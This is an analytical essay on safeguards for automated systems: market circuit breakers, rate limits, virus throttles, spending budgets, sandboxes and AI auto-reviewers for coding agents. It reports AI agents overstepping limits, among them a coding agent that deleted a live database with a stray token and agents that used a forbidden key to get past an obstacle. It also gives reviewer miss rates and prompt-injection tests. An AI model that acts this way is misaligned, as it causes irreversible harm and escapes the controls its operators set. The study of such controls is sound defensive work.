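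The program's only limit was its selling rate, set at 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. Heavy volume usually means plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-speed traders were passing the same contracts back and forth within seconds. Their reselling raised the volume and therefore the limit, so the program sold faster. On CME's volume figures, 9 per cent comes to about 6,600 contracts in the five minutes from 2:30 and 22,300 in the five minutes from 2:40, when far fewer real buyers remained.

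In 13 minutes, the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the market fell another 6.4 per cent. Waiting buy orders fell to 1 per cent of their earlier level. At 2:45:28, a CME safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds.

Stop Logic checks for chains of *stop orders*, which are standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a certain level. One forced sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If a chain would move the price beyond a set range (then six index points, or a little over half a per cent), the exchange stops matching orders, but traders can still enter, change and cancel them. Buyers began to return during the five-second pause, and the E-mini then rose more than 40 points in three minutes, according to CME Group. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because it then required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow.

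The E-mini reached its lowest price in the same second that the pause began, which is strong circumstantial evidence that the pause helped. But this was only one event, and the low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. Gensler asked whether an earlier pause would have been better. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after major news.

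Individual shares did worse because the pause covered only futures. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders moved to other exchanges that had no such rule. Less than two minutes later, Accenture shares sold for one cent. As with the stray token at PocketOS, restricting one route achieved little while another stayed open. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that in June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved halts across all US exchanges, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Price bands later replaced these halts.

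### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A price band does not stop a firm's software from buying shares by mistake at ordinary prices. Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how SMARS failed, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

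Knight's servers still held Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of the eight servers. The new software reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg, so when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began running the old function. Because the counter no longer stopped it, Power Peg kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled.

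The router produced more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own (a short position). It lost more than $460 million.

The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent orders. At that morning's average pace, the account passed its limit in less than a second. If Knight had automatically blocked further orders once its total exposure reached $100 million, the block would have taken effect after about 40 seconds. Knight had the technology, since one of its trading groups already shut down some strategies automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

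Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the growing positions came from. Before the opening, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

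Engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would not have required a diagnosis, but Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to do that.

The market access rule already required the automatic limit that Knight lacked. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule, but the staff had mostly checked that existing controls worked and never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under the rule, according to SEC (2013).

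### China's four-day circuit breaker

China's market-wide circuit breaker came into force at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved 5 per cent in either direction, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent (BOFIT, 2016).

The breaker closed the market on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January. The market traded for only 13 minutes on 7 January, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). Prices reached the 7 per cent threshold about two minutes after trading resumed from the 15-minute pause.

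The authorities suspended China's circuit breaker that night. A spokesman for the securities regulator, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. Analysts thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. Anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause knew that a further fall of two percentage points would leave them unable to trade until the next day. In the United States, the second halt requires a further fall of six percentage points and lasts only 15 minutes.

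### The magnet effect

Economists call this rush to trade before a halt the *magnet effect*, because the threshold seems to attract the price. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the effect arises even though every investor behaves sensibly.

The model has two groups of investors, one keener on shares than the other. Suppose each group has $100, and the keener group borrows $50 from the other to hold $150 of shares. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because the borrowers can sell as prices fall. They can't sell during a halt, and if shares lost more than two thirds of their value before trading resumed, the borrowers would owe more than they owned. The investors will not accept any chance of ruin, so they want to repay the whole loan before a halt begins.

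To do so, the borrowers must sell $50 of shares, and only the cautious group can buy them, which it will do only at a lower price. The share price reflects a mixture of the two groups' views when it is far from the threshold, but only the cautious view at the threshold. In between, each piece of bad news makes the shares worth less and also makes a halt more likely, which gives the borrowers another reason to sell.

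The researchers compared this market with an identical one that had no breaker. According to MIT Sloan, the difference between the two shows the breaker's effect, and share prices were generally lower with a breaker. Near the threshold, trading surged, prices became much more volatile, and large falls became more likely relative to large rises.

A simpler calculation shows why higher volatility matters. If prices move at random with no overall trend, the chance of reaching a threshold before the end of the day is:

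*P = 2 × Φ(−d / s)*

Here *d* is the distance to the threshold, *s* is the standard deviation of the price change over the rest of the day, and *Φ* gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. When the market is two percentage points above the threshold and *s* is also two points, the chance of a halt is 32 per cent. If fear of the halt doubles *s*, the chance rises to 62 per cent, even though nothing about the companies being traded has changed.

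Chen and colleagues also found that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It does harm when it prevents them from sharing risk, but it can help when it stops them from speculating on mistaken beliefs.

The usual defence of halts is that they give buyers time to arrive. In the model, investors are always watching and ready to trade, so a pause can't bring in anyone new. But in May 2010 many buyers had withdrawn, and a pause gave them a chance to return. The model seems to fit better when prices fall while everyone is already paying attention and many people have borrowed.

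Evidence from real markets is weaker, because a market close to its threshold is usually falling for other reasons. In January 2016 China's currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The market's loss might have grown quickly from 5 to 7 per cent even without a circuit breaker.

Chen and colleagues report that trading data support their predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of Chinese shares that rose to their individual daily price limits during the slump. By one measure, the pull towards those limits became six times stronger when the whole market was within three percentage points of a halt. This suggests that the two kinds of limit interact, but because the shares were rising, it is weak evidence about panicked sellers. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit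 breakers in China* found that the halts delayed the market in reaching a new price and added to volatility. Other research on intraday prices found no magnet effect in China. The disagreement isn't surprising, since there were only two days of halts to study.

The American halts of March 2020 went better. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed all four and concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm. The group had an interest in that conclusion, since its members included the exchanges that operate the breaker. But on none of the four days did the market fall as far as the second threshold, 13 per cent, whereas in China prices had fallen quickly from the first threshold to the second.

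Triggering halts by high volatility instead of a set price may weaken the magnet effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows mathematically that this reduces the side effects of a halt. Some futures markets already pause trading when prices move too fast. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause for S&P 500 futures overnight if prices move more than 3.5 per cent within an hour. Shorter pauses should also help, because traders who fear being locked in until the next day have a strong reason to sell immediately, while very few would accept a bad price to avoid a five-second wait.

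### South Korea's year of halts

South Korea has used its trading halts heavily in 2026. Besides a market-wide circuit breaker, it has a *sidecar*, which suspends only program trading, for five minutes and in one direction (buying or selling). This is the closest any major market comes to a forced halt for machines alone, since people can still place ordinary orders. On the main market, KOSPI, the sidecar is triggered when futures on the largest shares move at least 5 per cent and stay there for a minute.

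By 23 September, sidecars had fired 49 times on KOSPI and 32 times on the smaller Kosdaq market, compared with 26 and 19 times in 2008, during the global financial crisis (Im, 2026, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*). Often they did not stop prices from falling. On 28 and 29 July, sell-side sidecars fired early in the day, but prices kept dropping until the full circuit breaker halted the market (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). The same thing happened on Kosdaq on 15 October, and the index rebounded by about 5 per cent the next day (The Korea Times, 2026, *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase*).

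On 6 November, KOSPI fell more than 8 per cent within three minutes of opening, after technology shares slumped overnight in New York. The exchange halted trading for 20 minutes, its tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reported that a sidecar followed soon after trading resumed. Traders had several hours before the opening to think about the news from New York, so they probably learned little from another 20 minutes. The exchange activated sidecars again on two consecutive trading days later that month, the second on 23 November, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

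Critics cited by Lee say that orders build up during the five-minute pause and arrive all at once afterwards, and that investors rush to trade as the threshold approaches. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, replied that prices had risen too far and some correction was inevitable. The sidecar's designers also originally wanted only to keep sudden moves in futures from spreading to shares through program trading, so a continued fall doesn't show that it failed. A fairer test would compare days when futures moved just under 5 per cent with days when they moved just over it.

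The United States used sidecars from 1988 to 1999 and abandoned them after the SEC found that halts could interfere with price discovery. Hong Kong slows trading instead of stopping it. When a major share moves too far from its price five minutes earlier, trading continues for five minutes but only within a fixed band. This resembles the "slow" command for the taxiing aircraft.

### AI traders, and AI systems outside markets

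Under the American market access rule, a broker must put an AI agent's orders through the same checks as orders from an older trading program or a person. MiFID II's rules on algorithmic trading cover any computer that sets details such as the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement, which would include most trading agents. Both sets of rules apply whether or not anyone understands why the agent is trading.

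Checks on each firm are less useful when many agents make the same decision. Suppose a thousand agents built on the same model read the same headline, and each sells $1 million of one company's shares. Every order may pass its broker's checks, but together the orders would put $1 billion of shares on the market. Only a price band or a market-wide circuit breaker would respond to the combined effect.

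A company could apply the control Knight lacked by setting a cumulative limit on the records that all its coding agents together can delete. A dashboard that only displays the total would not enforce this limit, so the company would still have the same gap as Knight.

Outside financial markets, the magnet effect applies only where somebody knows the threshold and can act on it. An intruder who knows that security software will isolate a computer after ten suspicious connections can stop at nine, or copy the most valuable files first. Automatic braking doesn't have this problem, since a pedestrian doesn't step out sooner because a car is about to brake.

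A trading halt does unusually little harm. Shareholders still own their shares, and although a fund that urgently needs cash may suffer, nothing physical is in motion. Freezing the software of a car travelling at 30 metres per second would leave it moving with nobody in control, and it would cover 150 metres in five seconds. The car needs a backup controller to steer while it slows down. Stopping a coding agent is more like halting a market, since most databases are not harmed when the agent stops. But a market halt works by giving buyers time to return, and they have a financial reason to do so. If a safeguard halts a coding agent at three in the morning, nobody will respond unless the company has arranged for someone to be called.

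## Rate limits, budgets and software agents

If an agent starts to misbehave at three in the morning and nobody looks until eight, the damage depends on how much it can do in five hours. A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period, whether or not any of them looks dangerous, which limits the damage until someone can deal with the fault.

The obvious kind of rate limit, which counts actions and resets the count to zero every hour, allows bursts around each reset. An agent capped at 100 emails an hour could send 100 at 2:59 and another 100 at 3:01, which is 200 emails in two minutes without breaking the limit.

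### The token bucket

Engineers avoid this problem with a *token bucket*. The method is common in computer networks, where Shenker's *Guaranteed Quality of Service* (1997), an internet standard, uses it to describe a flow of data. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* new ones a minute. Each action uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the action has to wait. A full bucket gains no more tokens, so an agent that is idle for a week can't save up a week's allowance.

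At the start of any period, then, the agent has at most *b* tokens. In *t* minutes it gains at most *rt* more. Every action costs a token, so the number of actions in that time can't exceed:

*b + rt*

This limit holds for any period, whenever it begins, so the allowance never doubles at a set time such as three o'clock. If a bucket holds ten tokens and gains two a minute, an agent that starts with a full bucket can take ten actions at once, which suits work that comes in bursts, and then one every 30 seconds. An empty bucket refills after five minutes without any actions.

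*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on networks, describes variations that would also suit agents. Larger items can use more tokens, so a command that deletes 100 records could use 100. The system can refuse an action instead of delaying it, or flag it and let it through, for example for a person to check later. Designers can also make each action pass two buckets, a small one that limits sudden bursts and a larger, slower one that limits the long-run average.

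### How much damage can get through

Let *c* be the largest loss that a single action can cause, and *T* the time until someone stops the system. The total loss is then at most:

*c × (b + rT)*

Suppose an agent issues refunds of up to $50 each and starts giving them to people who are owed nothing. Staff take 30 minutes to notice and switch it off. With the bucket above, the agent can issue at most 10 + 2 × 30 = 70 refunds, costing up to $3,500. With no limit, an agent issuing 100 refunds a second could issue 180,000, costing up to $9 million.

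This calculation doesn't depend on why the agent went wrong, so Manheim and Homewood's objection that designers can't foresee every dangerous scenario is weaker here than against most preset limits. The designers still have to know *c*, however.

*T* is usually the least certain of the four numbers. If the same fault begins at midnight and nobody looks until eight, the bound rises to 970 refunds and $48,500. A second bucket that holds 40 tokens and gains 20 an hour would lower the bound to 200 refunds and $10,000. A fixed total of 100 refunds, which only a person can renew, would limit the loss to $5,000 no matter how late the staff arrived.

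Designers can also base a rate limit on the loss they are willing to accept. If a company can tolerate losing $1,000 in 30 minutes and its maximum refund is $50, it can allow 20 refunds in that time, for instance five at once and then one every two minutes. If its customers need refunds faster than that, it has to notice faults sooner or lower the maximum.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound can never be smaller than *c*, because a full bucket always lets the first action through. The agent at PocketOS did all its damage with one command, so a rate limit would not have helped. Such cases need a safeguard that makes the single action less harmful, such as Railway's 48-hour delay.

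The bound also applies to each bucket separately. As *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* notes for data traffic, *N* senders with a bucket each can together send *N* times as much as one sender. A thousand refund agents, all within their limits, could together lose $3.5 million in the same half hour. To prevent that, the company has to make every agent and account draw on one shared bucket.

Some harm is too slow for a rate limit to affect. One mistaken refund a minute stays within a limit of two a minute, but over a year it adds up to 525,600 refunds and about $26 million. Slow harm does leave time for ordinary oversight. An accountant who checks the books every month would find the fault after about $2 million in mistaken refunds.

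A rate limit can do harm in an emergency. Suppose a company learns that 500 passwords have leaked and tells an agent to cancel them all. If the limit allows ten cancellations immediately and two a minute after that, the agent needs just over four hours. The company could give cancellations their own bucket with room for 500, but a faulty agent could then lock out 500 people at once. That risk is probably worth taking, because people who are locked out can get new passwords the same day.

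### Slowing down a computer worm

A rate limit can also shorten *T* if the system treats an attempt to exceed the limit as an alarm. In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, described such a limit in *Throttling Viruses*. The limit mainly targeted worms, malicious programs that copy themselves between computers without anyone's help.

To spread fast, a worm has to contact many machines that the infected computer has not contacted before. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues report in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* that the Nimda worm tried around 400 new machines a second. An ordinary computer contacts a new web server about once a second at most.

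The *virus throttle* doesn't try to keep a worm out. It limits the connections that leave a computer, in case the computer is already infected:

1. The throttle keeps a list of five machines that the computer has recently contacted, and lets connections to them through at once.
2. A connection to any other machine joins a queue.
3. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue and updates the list.
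4. If 100 connections are waiting, the throttle blocks all new ones, and the IT staff can be called in.

If a worm tries *v* new machines a second, the queue grows by *v* − 1 every second, so it should reach 100 after:

*100 / (v − 1)* seconds

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) reports tests of the throttle on real worms and on a harmless test worm with adjustable speed. An article by the same team in Virus Bulletin, a computer-security magazine, adds results for the slower speeds.

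| New machines tried per second | Stopping time from the formula | Measured stopping time | Connections that got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 seconds | 106.1 seconds | 104 |
| 5 | 25 seconds | 26.5 seconds | 25 |
| 20 | 5.3 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 5 |
| 100 | 1.0 second | 0.9 seconds | 1 |
| 850 (the SQL Slammer worm) | 0.1 seconds | 0.02 seconds | None |

The throttle stopped Nimda within a quarter of a second, after one connection. The faster a worm tries to spread, the sooner the throttle stops it. Worms too slow to form a queue would get through, but the researchers point out that other defences have time to deal with those.

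The throttle also caused very little trouble for ordinary users. In a two-month trial with three people, about 98 per cent of connections went through without delay. The longest wait was five seconds, which happened once in more than 80,000 connections. The queue never held more than five connections, so false alarms should be very rare with the threshold set at 100. From the start, a worm behaves very differently from a person browsing the web, whereas automatic braking has to distinguish between drivers who behave similarly at first.

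Some machines behave like worms while doing legitimate work. The researchers list web crawlers, which collect pages from many sites, and servers that look up internet addresses. An AI agent that gathers information from hundreds of websites would also look like a worm.

A throttled computer can still be infected by a worm, so throttling mostly protects other people's machines, and how well it does so depends on how many are throttled. On a network of 16 unthrottled computers, the Nimda worm infected every machine in about 20 minutes. Throttling half of them made hardly any difference. With 12 throttled, the worm took an hour or more to infect them all, and with all 16 throttled it did not spread.

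Balthrop and colleagues, who included Williamson, calculated that limiting every computer to connecting to one new web server a second would slow the Nimda worm 400-fold, so a one-day outbreak would take more than a year. They suggested that rate limits could help wherever an attack or a cascading failure spreads faster than people can respond.

### Budgets for AI agents

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or open a web page. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. The software can end the run after a fixed number of steps, tool calls, minutes or dollars.

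Even a crude limit of this kind helps when an agent is stuck. The DevToolPicks blog post *AI Agents Are Burning Through Bills Overnight* mentions an agent that made 14,000 redundant tool calls in a loop and ran up a $437 bill. That is about three cents a call, so a cap of 200 calls would have ended the run at roughly $6. Such a low cap would also cut off many long tasks that were going well, so whoever sets it needs some idea of how many steps the work should take.

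Spending is harder to limit than steps because the bills arrive late. Cloud companies' billing alerts run about a day behind actual spending, according to InfoQ (2026). A company that relies on these alerts has a *T* of at least a day, and someone still has to read the alert and act on it. Knight Capital's staff did not act on the 97 emails they received.

The marketing-data company Improvado has published an account of a night when its own agents spent $1,768. Their prompt included an instruction not to use a particular key for a paid service. When an agent ran into an obstacle, it found the key in its local environment and kept working, and no alert fired. Improvado concluded that an instruction in a prompt is only a request.

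A spending cap on the key would have limited the spending. If the agents spent evenly over eight hours, they used about $220 an hour, and a $50 cap would have stopped them after about 14 minutes. Storing the key where the agents could not reach it would have prevented the spending. Improvado has since replaced the sentence with both kinds of control.

A budget limits only the spending it tracks. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, describes an agent that ran up charges on Amazon's cloud service by setting up computing resources for itself. A cap on language model spending would not have covered these charges, because they were on a different bill.

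Large companies can overspend even when no single agent is out of control. Uber reportedly used up its AI coding budget for 2026 within four months, and in one survey 68 per cent of American companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year, according to Fortune (2026). Much of this overspending probably came from ordinary use by many people. A cap on each run would not have prevented that, because every run could stay under its cap while the total went over budget, as with the thousand refund agents that each have a separate bucket.

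### Permissions that the model can't change

The agent that deleted PocketOS's data never came near a limit on money or steps. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by using the stray token to delete a storage volume.

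The volume held the live database, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway stored the backups there too. The deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would have had almost no chance to stop it.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent gave a list of safety rules it said it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot, and the list is poor evidence of why the agent acted. If the agent did have those rules, they were only instructions, like Improvado's line about the key.

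A token with narrower permissions would have kept the agent away from the live data, and backups stored separately would have made the same command much less harmful.

A *sandbox*, a closed-off area in which a program runs, could have helped too. OpenAI's *Codex*, the manual for a different coding agent, describes a sandbox that the operating system enforces, so the model can't override it. The agent can normally change files only in its current workspace, and it has no network access unless somebody turns it on. With those limits, a call to Railway would have needed approval.

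The sandbox also blocks a lot of harmless work. Agents often need to download a software package or look something up, and each time somebody has to decide whether to let them.

### What users do when an agent asks

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) used the company's records to examine how people handled these requests. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

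Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of *turns*, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The researchers think that people move from approving each action in advance (in the loop) to watching the work and stepping in (on the loop).

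That is plausible, but most interruptions probably have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more help. The study did not measure whether people who interrupted a harmful action did so in time.

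The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. If nobody checks the work until the end of a 45-minute turn, *T* is 45 minutes, and the refund agent's bucket would allow 100 refunds.

The researchers also examined almost a million tool calls that other companies' software had made through Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67 per cent) than on the simplest ones (87 per cent). Claude classified the calls, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

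Anthropic argues from this that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because that adds friction without necessarily improving safety. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but its later figures support it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the requests they see but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent presents for approval. People seem to read plans but click through individual commands, so it may be better to ask them fewer and larger questions.

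### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer an automatic reviewer, a second AI model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read files and edit those inside its project without review. The reviewer checks other commands and web requests in two stages. The first stage is fast, outputs only yes or no, and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case before deciding.

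OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that handles only requests to leave the Codex sandbox. In its example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720.

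| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the tools' output |
| Real requests blocked | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Cases of overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| What stops the run | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

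Like the gate in *Faramesh*, Anthropic's reviewer does not receive the agent's reasoning. In tests, it did worse when its input included the agent's explanations and the tools' output.

The two miss rates come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic's figure is also based on only 52 cases, of which the reviewer missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks for some code to be tidied up has not agreed to have the shared record of changes overwritten. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

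The first stage on its own misses only 6.6 per cent of the real cases, but it blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. The second stage cuts the false blocks to 0.4 per cent but lets more dangerous actions through. The lower rate matters because false blocks count towards the limit of 20. If their only effect were a single retry, which Anthropic says is usually all they require, the exchange would seem a poor one. At 8.5 per cent, an agent that took only harmless actions would reach the limit after about 235 actions, and at 0.4 per cent after about 5,000.

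In August 2026 Anthropic made the reviewer the default for most individual and team subscribers, after comparing it with people. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that the testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while the reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer missed, so having both would have added almost nothing. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

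The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer who could lose a real database may read more carefully. The comparison is with a person clicking through routine requests. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic's evidence from actual use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the reviewer. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

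The company also commissioned tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded with it off, so these tests can't show that the reviewer added much. The software developer Simon Willison had argued in March that protections based on AI are unpredictable by nature, and that coding agents should run by default in a sandbox with fixed rules about files and network connections. Codex combines its reviewer with such a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer guarantees nothing and is not meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

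When the reviewer blocks an action, it sends back its reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. If the blocks continue, both systems stop the agent, much as the virus throttle reacts to a growing queue. OpenAI's rule, which it calls a circuit breaker, counts only the last 50 reviews, so occasional false denials don't build up over a long run the way they do towards Anthropic's limit of 20.

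Some harm can occur before either rule takes effect. If an agent attempts three different dangerous actions and the reviewer has a 17 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 43 per cent. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code hands the decision to the user. In an unattended run there is no user to ask, so it shuts the agent down and leaves any half-finished work as it is.

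## Automated cyber-defence

An automatic reviewer like Claude Code's checks each command before it runs. Defenders of a company's network can't do this with an intruder's commands, so they have to recognise an attack from the traces it leaves and respond while it is still going on.

### Twenty-nine minutes

The first computer an intruder gets into is rarely worth much. Ransomware criminals, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, can demand more if they reach the whole network. *Breakout time* is how long an intruder takes to move from the first computer or account to another computer, or to gain greater privileges. The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data began to leave the network within four minutes.

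MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 essay by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, describes a common way for an intruder to get from one computer to others. Someone from the IT department logs in to an employee's computer remotely, using an account that also works on many other machines. Windows keeps a scrambled version of the password, called a hash, in the computer's memory. An intruder who is already on the computer copies the hash. Many systems accept the hash in place of the password, so the intruder can log in wherever the IT department can.

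If the defenders disconnect the computer before the intruder reaches a second one, the company loses the use of one machine. Suppose the security software raises an alert after one minute, the alert waits 15 minutes in a queue, an analyst takes ten minutes to check it, and the IT department takes another 20 to disconnect the computer. The response takes 46 minutes and ends 17 minutes after the average intruder has reached a second machine. If the software disconnects the computer itself five seconds after the alert, the response takes 65 seconds. That is fast enough to stop the average intruder, but not the one who reached a second machine in 27 seconds.

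CrowdStrike sells protection against fast attacks, so it benefits from alarming figures. But its 29-minute average may understate how fast most intruders were, because a few slow intrusions can raise an average a lot.

### From alert to containment

Microsoft builds an automatic response of this kind, which it calls attack disruption, into its security software, Defender. Suppose that at two in the morning somebody logs in to an accountant's account from an unfamiliar place. A minute later the accountant's computer runs a program that reads stored passwords, and then it tries to connect to forty other machines. Defender would handle this roughly as follows:

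1. It combines the separate alerts from the account system and the computer into one incident.
2. It works out which computers and accounts the attacker controls, in this case one of each.
3. If the evidence is strong enough, it isolates the computer, suspends the account, or both.
4. Staff investigate in the morning and then reconnect the computer and restore the account.

If the evidence is weaker, an analyst has to decide. Defender can choose among several actions, which differ in how much they disrupt:

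| Action | What it blocks | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Most of its network traffic | Its connection to the security services, so that staff can investigate |
| Disable an account | Every login with that account | Other people's accounts |
| Contain a user | The account's access to protected computers | The account itself, and normal business communication where possible |
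| Block an address | Traffic from a suspicious device that Defender does not manage | Traffic between other machines |

Microsoft says it keeps its confidence in these actions at 99 per cent or higher. By confidence it means the detectors' *precision*, the share of containments that respond to real attacks. At 99 per cent, one containment in a hundred affects an innocent user. Such precision is very hard to achieve when attacks are rare. In the braking example, ten situations in a million were real emergencies. If attacks were equally rare, a detector that caught 99 per cent of them would reach 99 per cent precision only if it raised no more than one false alarm in every ten million harmless situations. Combining alerts helps, because an accountant may well log in from an airport but is unlikely to start collecting passwords there.

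Precision does not measure missed attacks. A detector that acted only on the most obvious tenth of attacks could be 99 per cent precise while missing the other nine tenths.

The threshold rule for emergency braking suggests acting on much weaker evidence. If isolating an office computer for a morning costs $200, and doing so during a real attack prevents $200,000 of damage, the software should act whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 0.1 per cent. For a server that holds a hospital's patient records, where a lost morning might cost $200,000, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

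Microsoft has good reasons to be stricter. A doubtful alert can still go to an analyst, who may respond later, so acting immediately prevents less than the full $200,000. Also, if the software acted on alerts with a 0.1 per cent probability of being a real attack, it would isolate 999 computers needlessly for every attack it stopped, and most companies would switch it off within days.

### Limits on the defence

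Because the right threshold depends on the machine, customers can treat some machines differently. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exempt accounts, network addresses and groups of devices. For a group of devices, a customer can choose full automation, no automation or one of three settings in between, the strictest of which requires a person to approve every remedy. An intruder who found out which machines were exempt would know where to hide, and Microsoft advises against exemptions because they weaken the protection.

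A company can also limit how much of its network the software may isolate at once. If a company with 2,000 computers requires a person's approval after the first 100, a faulty detection rule could disconnect at most a twentieth of them without approval. But the cap also applies during a real outbreak. MalwareTech recalls that the number of machines infected with the SQL Slammer worm in 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected computer becomes 128 in a minute, and the software would reach its cap before anyone had read the first alert. Instead of stopping at the cap, the software could switch to a milder measure, such as slowing new connections the way the virus throttle does, which would do little harm to healthy computers.

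Software can also try the most easily reversible action first. Reconnecting an isolated computer takes a few clicks, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Wiping a computer and reinstalling everything removes an intruder more thoroughly, but it destroys any work that wasn't backed up.

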